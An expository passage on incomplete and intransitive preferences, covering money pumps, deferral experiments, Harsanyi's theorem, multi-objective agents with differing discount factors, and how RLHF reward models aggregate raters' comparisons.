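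Anyone with an exact value for the mug should name the same sum in either of these last two groups. The gap of $2.14 between them can't come from ownership, and it fits the idea that people avoid committing themselves when they are unsure. The gap between sellers and buyers was about twice as large, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The experiment, in which no student traded a real mug, leaves open whether ownership adds anything.

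### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences can cost a person money without limit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a dean who offers a candidate three job contracts, A, B and C. The candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays the dean $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

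Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the money pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't establish transitivity in general. Critics have also disputed both steps of the argument: that a person with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and that being exploitable would make him irrational.

The company's judgements contain no cycle, but the gaps in them are still dangerous. If the company felt free to pick either of two incomparable answers, it could go from A+ to C and then to A, like somebody who treats incomparable options as ties. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, accepts that people who lack preference judgements endanger the goals they do have if they choose arbitrarily, and he therefore recommends keeping the status quo.

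His remedy works in a simple series of offers. Each new answer dominates the one before it, and dominance is transitive, so the latest answer dominates all the earlier ones. To exploit the cycle in the company's choices, somebody would have to get it to switch from A to A+, from A+ to C and from C back to A. The company would agree only to the first switch.

### When keeping the status quo is not enough

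Mandler himself noticed in 2005 that people who hold several goods at once can still refuse trades that together would leave them better off. Suppose a family owns two cars with the same scores as A and C, this time for safety and comfort. A dealer offers C+ = (3, 3.5) in exchange for A, and then A+ in exchange for C. Neither new car dominates the one it would replace, so the family declines both offers. If it had accepted both, it would own A+ and C+, which dominate the two cars it has now.

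People who look only at the current offer can also miss a gain that takes two steps. Suppose somebody has A and knows she can swap C for A+ later. She would have to accept C first, but C doesn't dominate A, so she keeps A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal analysis of agents whose preferences have gaps, distinguishes two standards for such agents. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Somebody who keeps A here is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

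*Choices without preferences* considers another policy, treating one's own arbitrary choices as precedents and accepting whatever follows from them by transitivity. When the family keeps A instead of taking C+, it commits to rating A at least as high as C+. Since A+ dominates A and C+ dominates C, it must then rate A+ above C and accept the dealer's second offer. It ends up with A and A+, and no other pair of cars it could have had dominates this pair.

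The simulations in *Choices without preferences* compare following precedents with keeping the status quo and with choosing at random whenever neither option dominates. Two simulated traders, each with two goods, receive the same 50 offers but follow different policies. Over a million runs per comparison, random choice often lost to each of the other policies, meaning that the other trader's goods dominated. Following precedents beat keeping the status quo in 0.34% of runs and never lost to it. The trap that Mandler found did occur in these conditions, but rarely.

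Precedents are useful only to traders who remember them. When traders had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, keeping the status quo sometimes came out ahead, and at 10% its advantage was much larger. These results need careful interpretation because the comparison between policies is itself not transitive. One policy can often dominate a second, and the second a third, without the first ever dominating the third.

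The precedent policy makes a person's choices transitive, which gives defenders of transitivity some encouragement. Suppose the company stores its precedents as limits on the weight it gives to safety in a weighted sum. Keeping A when offered C implies a weight of at least 1/2, and keeping C when offered A+ implies a weight of at most 3/7. No weight satisfies both limits, so the company can't make both choices and the cycle disappears. With each new precedent, the company acts more as if it had had a complete ranking all along.

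Gustafsson goes further and argues that money pumps support every axiom of expected utility theory. When somebody trades A+ for C and then C for A, one can blame the incomplete preferences, which permitted each trade, or the lack of a policy for acting on them. Gustafsson and Mandler disagree about which is at fault. Mandler's proof of safety in simple cases favours blaming the lack of a policy, because the same preferences do no harm if the person keeps the status quo. But the family with two cars needs a policy that brings its choices closer to a complete and transitive ranking.

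Rational people's choices can also be intransitive even if "better than" is transitive. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) suggests that they may regard some options as incommensurate and keep the status quo to avoid ending up with something worse. He is replying to the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who have argued that "better than" is intransitive, a view he thinks very likely leads to scepticism about practical reasoning.

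### Conditions weaker than transitivity

Some philosophers and economists would require less than transitivity even of a person's judgements. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that transitivity forces people to compare options they may have no basis for comparing. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out loops that contain a strict preference and is enough to prevent money pumps. If every pair of options is ranked, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity.

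Bradley's example is a teacher who knows three students' marks only within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

When two students' ranges in a subject overlap, the teacher treats them as level in that subject. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks that she may do so but doesn't have to.

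The example depends on calling Bob and Carol equal. Under Pareto dominance they are incomparable, and a teacher who left them unranked would make only one comparison, Ann over Bob, which raises no problem for transitivity. The example is therefore a reason to weaken transitivity only for someone who thinks opposite strengths can add up to a tie.

If we read each of the company's choices as a strict preference, they form a cycle and violate Suzumura consistency. In *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) instead require only that a person choose something at least as good as a *reference option*, such as the status quo. They call this *non-deteriorating choice*. When the company keeps A instead of C, we then learn only that A is at least as good as itself. The switch from A to A+ is the only informative choice in the table, so there is no cycle. If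 the company had switched from A to A+, then to C, and then back to A, its choices would reveal a cycle under this reading too.

Bossert and Suzumura assume that no two different options are equally good, since otherwise one could justify any choice by declaring everything equal. They then compare 20 versions of non-deteriorating choice, which place different conditions on the underlying preferences, such as completeness, transitivity or Suzumura consistency. The versions fall into two groups, depending on whether they permit cycles in those preferences, and all versions within a group allow the same choices. Once cycles are ruled out, requiring a complete and transitive ranking therefore excludes no further choices. But non-deteriorating choice is a weak standard, because a company that never changed its answer would meet it, even when offered an answer that dominates its own.

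### Adding a third option

People's choice between two options can also depend on what else is on the menu. Bradley proposes a rule under which this is reasonable. The rule excludes an option if something on the menu is strictly better than it, or strictly better than an option connected to it by ties. If only Ann and Carol apply for a prize, the teacher may choose either. If Bob also applies, she must choose Ann, because Ann is better than Bob and Bob is Carol's equal. For a finite set of options, Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option to choose exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent.

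The *attraction effect*, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, also depends on the menu. Suppose D = (2, 2) is a poor answer that C dominates but A doesn't. People choose C much more often when D is added to a menu of A and C. A different decoy, such as (4, 0.5), which A dominates but C doesn't, would favour A. The same person may therefore choose C over A from one menu and A over C from another, which is a cycle of two options.

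Somebody who picks any undominated option has no reason to behave like this, because A and C are undominated with or without D. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, adds the condition that a person picks an option only if she prefers nothing else on the menu to it and prefers it to at least one other option there. From A, C and D, only C meets this condition. From A and C alone, neither does. In one version of the model, the person then picks either option; in the other, she postpones the choice. If she already has one of the options, she keeps it unless she prefers another. A single incomplete ranking can therefore explain the attraction effect, postponed choices and status quo maintenance.

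The model exaggerates the attraction effect, because adding D makes A drop out completely, whereas in experiments people only choose the other option more often. The model is also a questionable guide to good choice, because A drops out just for having no worse option on the menu, even though no option is better than it.

Gerasimou's 2018 *dominant-choice* model sets a stricter condition for choosing. A person picks an option only if she prefers it to every other option on the menu, and otherwise postpones the decision. Offered A and C, she would postpone whether or not D was also available, so the model does not produce the attraction effect. It does not produce cycles either, because she picks x when y is available only if she judges x better than y, and these judgements are transitive.

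To test such a model, economists have to record postponed choices correctly. Suppose someone picks A+ when offered A+ and A, but picks nothing when offered A+ and C. If "nothing" counts as an ordinary option, she appears to prefer A+ to nothing in the first case and nothing to A+ in the second. Gerasimou avoids this false reversal by recording that she chose none of the options in the second case.

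### Letting people postpone the choice

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that intransitive choices often arise when experimenters force people to choose between incomparable options. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested this at the University of St Andrews. They showed students all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in brand and features. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also click "I'm not choosing now".

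At the end, the computer picked one menu for each student, who then had to make a final choice from it. One student in four won the headset they chose. Winners paid a small fee if they had postponed (£1 in the first experiment, £0.50 in the second) and a larger fee if they had chosen a headset and then changed their mind (£4 or £6). About a third of the students who could postpone did so at least once, and these students postponed on about half the menus.

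The table gives the share of students in the two experiments whose choices between headsets contained no contradiction. The decisive group scored in the bottom third on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and the indecisive group scored in the top third.

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 57% | 71% |
| Decisive students | 70% | 72% |
| Indecisive students | 47% | 78% |

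The overall difference is significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018), but not in either one alone. The indecisive students account for most of it, as one would expect if the contradictions come from forcing people to choose between options they can't compare.

However, students who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who choose at random from the same menus. About 10% of the simulated choosers were free of contradictions in the group that could postpone, compared with almost none in the group that had to choose. Subtracting these rates from the students' own reduces the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to about 4. Practice may also explain some of the gap, because the students who had to choose became more consistent as they went on. Leaving out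 everybody's first five choices reduces the uncorrected gap to 8 points.

The dominant-choice model fitted better than ordinary utility maximisation for 81% of the students who postponed. This is an easy test, because somebody who maximises utility over the headsets never postpones, so every postponed choice counts against utility maximisation. On the stricter test of explaining all of a student's decisions, the dominant-choice model succeeded for 30% of those who postponed.

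Only a minority of the contradictions in these experiments were cycles across pairs. Every student whose choices contained a longer cycle had also reversed a choice between two headsets when the rest of the menu changed, and cycles within the two-headset menus were uncommon. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, at the University of Alicante, that offered only pairs, the 15 that can be formed from six lotteries. Cycles were more frequent there, but the group that could postpone was not significantly more consistent overall than the group that had to choose. Among the students who could postpone, those who did were more consistent than those who never did.

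## Objectives that discount the future at different rates

A fixed weighted sum of the objectives would avoid the intransitive choices described so far, because it ranks all the options in a single order. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using such a sum. His theorem was about a society that combines its members' interests, but machine learning researchers have since applied it to reinforcement-learning agents with several rewards. They found that if an agent discounts one objective's future rewards more heavily than another's, fixed weights can lead it to make plans and then abandon them.

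### Why the axioms lead to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It starts from four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: the relation "at least as good as" is transitive.
- *Continuity*: if y lies between x and z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y.
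- *Independence*: mixing x and y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

A chooser who satisfies all four axioms acts as if each outcome had a number, its *utility*, and picks the lottery with the highest average utility. We assign the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. By continuity, any other outcome is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise, so the outcome's utility is p. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. The lottery then becomes a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's average utility.

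Suppose each objective ranks lotteries in this way, and so does the agent as a whole. Harsanyi added *Pareto indifference*, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries if they are equally good on every objective. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, plus a constant.

The replies to the painkiller question help show why. A coin toss between A and C has the same average scores as B. If the scores are utilities, Pareto indifference makes the coin toss as good as B. B's overall utility must therefore be halfway between those of A and C, as in any weighted sum.

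Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short general proof for a finite number of outcomes:

1. Write the utility of outcome k on objective i as uᵢ(k), and its utility to the agent as U(k).
2. Split U into W + R, where W is a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities plus a constant, and R is the remainder. One can choose W so that Σ R(k)uᵢ(k) = 0 for every objective i, and Σ R(k) = 0.
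3. Start with a lottery that gives every outcome the same probability, and add εR(k) to the probability of each outcome k, where ε is a small positive number. The probabilities still sum to 1.
4. The average utility on objective i changes by ε Σ R(k)uᵢ(k), which is 0. By Pareto indifference, the agent's average utility can't change either.
5. The agent's average utility changes by ε Σ R(k)U(k) = ε Σ R(k)². This is 0 only if every R(k) is 0, so U = W.

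Pareto indifference allows negative weights, since an agent that minimised the sum of its objectives would also satisfy it. To rule them out, we must require that a lottery at least as good on every objective is also at least as good overall.

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights either. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that lead to equal weights once each person's utility runs from 0 to 1. In one version of the rule, 0 and 1 stand for each person's worst and best options on the menu. If the menu has only two options, each person with a preference gives 1 to their preferred option and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote. With criteria instead of people, it would produce May's cycle of marriage partners. In the other version, 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best of all conceivable options, so the ranking doesn't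 depend on the menu and can't cycle.

### What a weighted sum can miss

If three policies have average scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, none dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, their combined scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, the third policy never has the highest combined score.

This is because the independence axiom requires an agent that prefers the third policy to each of the others to also prefer it to a coin toss between them. But the coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third policy's (0.4, 0.4).

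An agent that can randomise therefore loses nothing on average by ignoring the third policy. However, each toss leaves one objective with nothing, so somebody who cares about the result in each case may prefer the third policy, which gives something to both. A weighted sum also cannot reflect the view that a coin toss is fairer than always favouring the same side. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection against Harsanyi in 1967. With equal weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the coin toss all score 0.5.

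If the choice comes up repeatedly, the agent can also alternate between the first two policies, provided it remembers which one it used last. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that, under a fairness criterion that isn't a weighted sum, policies that use past events can do better than those that don't.

### When the discount factors differ

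Reinforcement-learning agents usually value a reward less the further away it is. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Some methods, such as the one in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), allow a different discount factor for each objective.

For example, a program might plan a student's evenings with two objectives, enjoyment and coursework. It gives the objectives equal weight, but the discount factor is 0.5 for enjoyment and 0.9 for coursework. On date 2, it can choose either 1 unit of enjoyment or 0.8 units of coursework.

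| | Enjoyment | Coursework | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from date 0 | 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 | 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 | coursework |
| Seen from date 2 | 1 | 0.8 | enjoyment |

The program plans to do the coursework but switches to enjoyment when the evening comes, although it has learned nothing new in the meantime.

Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022), in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, show that this problem is general. They combine the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference with *dynamic consistency*, which requires that an agent who prefers one of two plans with the same first step still prefers the rest of that plan after taking the step.

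A *Markovian* reward depends only on the agent's current state and action. Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that no Markovian combination of the objectives' rewards can satisfy all the axioms when the discount factors may differ.

The main idea of the proof is to compare the weights today with the weights tomorrow. Let Vᵢ be the value of a plan on objective i, rᵢ the reward from its first step, and V′ᵢ the value of the rest of the plan once that step is over. Then

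Vᵢ = rᵢ + γᵢV′ᵢ.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent maximises a weighted sum Σ wᵢVᵢ today. If the weights are fixed, it maximises Σ wᵢV′ᵢ tomorrow. But today it ranks plans that share the same first step by Σ wᵢγᵢV′ᵢ. If the possible plans are varied enough, the weights wᵢγᵢ and wᵢ always lead to the same choice only if they are proportional, which requires every objective with a nonzero weight to have the same discount factor. In the example, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9 the day before the choice and 1 to 1 on the day itself.

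Letting the weights vary with the agent's state doesn't solve the problem. To stick to its plans, the agent would have to multiply each weight by γᵢ at every step, so if it returned to an earlier state, it would need both the original weights and the reduced ones there.

Pitis links the result to procrastination. Suppose the student has the same choice every evening, indefinitely. Tonight, enjoyment is worth more than coursework, 1 to 0.8. For tomorrow, coursework is worth more, 0.72 to 0.5, and the same is true for every later evening. The program therefore plans one evening off followed by coursework every night. The next evening it makes the same plan again, so it never does the coursework. From the first evening, the plan is worth 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, but taking every evening off is worth only 2.

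Economists had already found a similar conflict in group decisions. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that if people have different discount factors, any time-consistent way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity must follow the preferences of just one person. They also ran experiments in which subjects chose on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

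### Reversals and cycles

On each date, the program ranks all its options by a weighted sum, so its preferences on that date are transitive. Its preferences reverse because its ranking on date 2 differs from its ranking on date 0, not because they form a cycle. Similarly, the adviser in the last experiments on gambles preferred different meeting places on different days.

A trader could still profit from the reversal. Suppose the program initially has an evening off scheduled for date 2. On date 0, it would pay up to 0.648 − 0.25 = 0.398 to exchange the evening off for coursework, and on date 2, it would pay up to 0.2 to change back. To profit again, the trader has to wait for another choice of this kind, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences would keep paying at a single moment.

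The reversal can also leave the program with a dominated result. Suppose it also chooses on date 0 between 0.5 units of enjoyment and 0.6 of coursework. It chooses coursework on date 0 and enjoyment on date 2. Discounted to date 0, this gives 0.25 for enjoyment and 0.6 for coursework. Choosing enjoyment first and coursework second would have given 0.5 and 0.648, which is better on both objectives. As with the family's two cars, choices that each look reasonable can together be worse than an available alternative.

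Objectives with different discount factors can also produce true cycles, if the agent combines them by voting. Jackson and Yariv prove this for a wide class of voting rules, including majority rule. For example, suppose three objectives count the same benefits but have discount factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75:

| Plan | Benefits on dates 0, 1, 2 | Value at 0.25 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
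| x | 5, 0, 24 | 6.5 | 11 | 18.5 |
| y | 0, 24, 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| z | 1, 15, 12 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 19 |

Plan x beats y on two of the three objectives, y beats z on two, and z beats x on two. This is May's cycle again, and it arises at date 0, before any preferences could have changed. An equally weighted sum gives each plan 36, so all three tie.

### Weights that depend on history

The program can keep its plans if it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. On date 2, the weights are 0.25 for enjoyment and 0.81 for coursework. Enjoyment is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and coursework is worth 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, the same values as on date 0. The program therefore does the coursework.

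The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because the same evening counts differently depending on how many steps came before it. The program only has to track the current weight of each objective, not the full history, which is why Pitis's solution adds just one parameter per objective. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the choices, so the axioms don't determine a single discount factor for the combined reward.

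Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a weighted sum of objectives with different discount factors is time consistent only if its weights change in this way. They distinguish time consistency from *time invariance*, which means ranking future plans the same way on every date. When discount factors differ, fixed weights give only time invariance, and changing weights give only time consistency. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's result depends on requiring both. They also show that the changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on each objective's lifetime total, discounted back to date 0.

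The drawback is that the objective with the least discounting eventually outweighs the others. In the example, the weight of coursework relative to enjoyment grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step, so by date 10 it is about 357 times its initial value. The program then almost never gives the student an evening off, while an identical program that started on date 10 would give the two objectives equal weight.

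Pitis discusses this problem as a dictatorship of the first period. Peitler and Schlag raise a related objection to judging a person's whole life by the preferences of her first self. Suppose her first self is indifferent between a little more consumption in period 1 and a little more in period 2. If her second self doesn't care about the past, it prefers the extra consumption in period 2, and her later selves are indifferent. The Pareto principle applied to all her selves then favours period 2, but her first self's utility ranks the two options equally.

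Changing weights therefore make most sense if the starting date has special importance, for example because the student chose her goals then. They are harder to justify if new people keep joining the group the agent serves. Millner and Heal think time invariance may better describe decisions that pass from one generation to the next.

### Giving up a different axiom

A designer who wants a Markovian reward could weaken the Pareto principle and use the same discount factor for every objective. But even a compromise between the original discount factors can make the agent reject improvements. Suppose a change adds 48 units to both enjoyment and coursework now, takes 140 from both at the next step, and adds 100 to both at the step after that. With the original discount factors, the change is worth 3 on each objective:

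- at 0.5: 48 − 70 + 25 = 3
- at 0.9: 48 − 126 + 81 = 3

With a common discount factor of 0.7, it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the agent turns it down.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes a solution that Feng and Ke proposed in 2018, which weakens the Pareto principle by also taking into account the preferences of later generations. This permits a common discount factor if it is higher than every individual's. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if Pareto indifference is weakened only very slightly, the agent's utility is still approximately a weighted sum.

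*Monotone additive statistics* gives up independence. Its method applies to a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. For each discount factor, the method finds the certain delay that is as good as the uncertain one, then averages these delays. If a coin toss decides whether the reward comes now or in two steps, the equivalent delay is 0.68 steps at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.95 steps at 0.9, which average to 0.81 with equal weights. Postponing everything by one step adds exactly one step to each delay, so the ranking doesn't change over time. However, the method covers only one reward, whereas reinforcement-learning agents typically collect rewards at many steps.

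A third possibility is to accept that the agent's preferences change and have it plan for this. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) looks for an *equilibrium* plan, one that the agent will have no reason to abandon later. An agent that follows such a plan can still end up with a dominated result. In the example with two choices, the program correctly predicts that it will choose enjoyment on date 2. But on date 0 it still prefers 0.6 units of coursework to 0.5 units of enjoyment, so it makes the same two choices as before.

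One could also give up completeness and leave trade-offs between the objectives open. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to this case in 2015. A set of utility functions, each a weighted sum, then represents the agent's preferences. If the set includes a wide enough range of weights, enjoyment and coursework are incomparable on both dates. The program can then follow Mandler's advice and treat its plan as the status quo. It will do the coursework on date 2 if that was the plan, but its preferences gave it no reason to plan coursework rather than an evening off. This solution also depends on history, because the program has to remember its plan.

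## One reward fitted to many people's comparisons

A designer who follows Harsanyi needs to know how much utility each option has on each objective. Chatbot developers rarely know this. They ask many people which of two replies is better and fit a single reward to the pooled answers. Because people disagree and may judge by different criteria, fitting the reward sets trade-offs that nobody has stated.

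### How developers train a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. Raters see a prompt with two replies and pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model r to all the comparisons at once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) to a total loss, and training looks for the r with the lowest total.
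3. The developer trains the chatbot to give replies with a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Ideally, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

The loss doesn't depend on who made a comparison or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or the criterion the rater has in mind. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A developer who trains one reward model on the whole dataset pools two objectives without labelling them.

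Each rater, or each hidden criterion, therefore acts as an objective. One reply dominates another if every rater prefers it.

### The fitted score follows the Borda count

Suppose five raters each compare every pair of the three replies to the painkiller question: the refusal A, the general advice B and the full answer C. Three raters rank the replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
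|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but the fitted model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

The average in the table is the reply's *Borda count*, named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. To see why the scores follow it, let σ be the logistic function and set the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero. This gives

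average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other replies z = Borda count of y.

At the best fit, each reply's average predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If we also compare each reply with itself and count this as a 50% result in both the predicted and actual shares, the average predicted share becomes the same increasing function of the score for every reply. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any kind of hidden context, as long as raters see all pairs equally often and the model can give each reply any score.

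*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, lists known weaknesses of Borda-like rules, including that they can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head. But no rater puts B last, which counts in its favour. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, which can also mean favouring bland ones.

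The small difference between A and B can have a large effect on the chatbot. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of B relative to A by e^(10 × 0.305), or about 21.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would win. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, which avoids both problems in this example. The fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many others they beat, and A comes first.

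Majority labels don't help when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants then raises utility by an average of 3.2 units per user, but loses 80% of the comparisons.

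They also tested the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF by training reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. They then tried the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two replies to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

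| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model keeps most of the first model's accuracy on helpfulness, but scores the harmful reply higher in a quarter of cases. If the developer has recorded which criterion each rater used, the model can take it as an input. For cases where nobody recorded it, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each reply and judging the reply by the low end. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the two groups of raters disagree about it. In one version of the method, using the low end instead of the average cut the rate at which harmful replies scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

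### A reply that everybody prefers can get a lower score

The Borda count respects Pareto dominance when each rater has a consistent ranking. If everybody prefers x to y, anyone who prefers y to some third reply also prefers x to that reply, so x wins more often than y. But this guarantee assumes the model can score each reply separately. A real reward model has to score replies that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features that replies share.

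In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest model of this kind. A reply's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and each rater ranks the replies by a weighted sum of the same features, using their own weights. The developer knows every rater's full ranking but not the weights behind it. Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can still rank one reply above another that dominates it.

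Their counterexample has six replies. The version below uses specific numbers and calls the two features detail and friendliness. Both are measured relative to reply M. Three quarters of the raters give detail a weight of 1 and friendliness a weight of 4. The other quarter give detail a weight of −1 and friendliness a weight of 0.

| Reply | Detail, friendliness | Score for 75% of raters | Score for 25% of raters | Fitted reward |
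|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.5 |
| K′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| L | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.8 |
| L′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |

M′ gets a lower reward than M, even though every rater prefers M′. The larger group likes the extra friendliness, and the smaller group likes having less detail.

A fit to K, L and M alone shows why. The raters split 75 to 25 on each of the three pairs, with the majority ranking K above L and both above M. The best fit therefore puts K as far above L as L is above M. K has one more unit of detail than L, and L has one more unit of both detail and friendliness than M. The two gaps can only be equal if friendliness has no weight, so the fitted weights are 0.76 for detail and 0 for friendliness. The rankings don't show that the majority prefers L to M mainly because L is friendlier.

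Adding K′, L′ and M′, which are close to the original three replies, brings the number of pairs to 15. Most of these pairs still pull the weights in the same direction, and the weights end up at about 0.71 and 0.08. For M′ to score above M, friendliness would need more than twice the weight of detail. Only the pair M and M′ directly favours such a weighting, and the two replies are so similar that the pair has little influence on the fit.

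A weighted sum of the raters' own utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would avoid this error. Weighting the two groups by their size gives 0.5 for detail and 3 for friendliness, which ranks M′ above M.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can occur with any loss function in a broad class of convex functions, which includes the logistic loss and the other common choices. The fitted reward also fails to reproduce the larger group's ranking, even though that ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair and a linear reward could reproduce it.

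A rule that uses only the majority's choice for each pair passes the second test but can still violate Pareto dominance. There may be no single set of weights that reproduces all the majority choices, in which case the fitted reward must contradict some of them. Because the rule ignores the size of each majority, the reward may contradict a unanimous choice instead of a narrow one.

Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Among the replies that can come first in such a ranking, the rule puts first the one that beats the most others. It then fills each later place in the same way. In the example, this gives the majority's ranking, with M′ above M.

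Applying the rule to m replies requires solving on the order of m² linear programs. It also requires knowing, for every pair, which reply the majority prefers and whether the choice is unanimous, but real datasets contain only a few comparisons per rater. The rule does not satisfy separability, so two groups of raters may produce the same ranking separately but a different one when pooled. It also determines only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them, and those gaps affect how far training moves the chatbot.

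Later work looks for solutions that need less computation. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can satisfy both conditions. They also extend the negative result to reward models that aren't linear. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the conditions less often than an ordinary linear fit on synthetic and real data. How to run it efficiently with many replies remains an open problem.

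Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. In the example, M and M′ are almost the same reply and their rewards differ by only 0.07, so this mistake would do little harm. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Still, the example shows that a reward model can get the easiest comparisons wrong even with complete and error-free data.

### Cycles among raters

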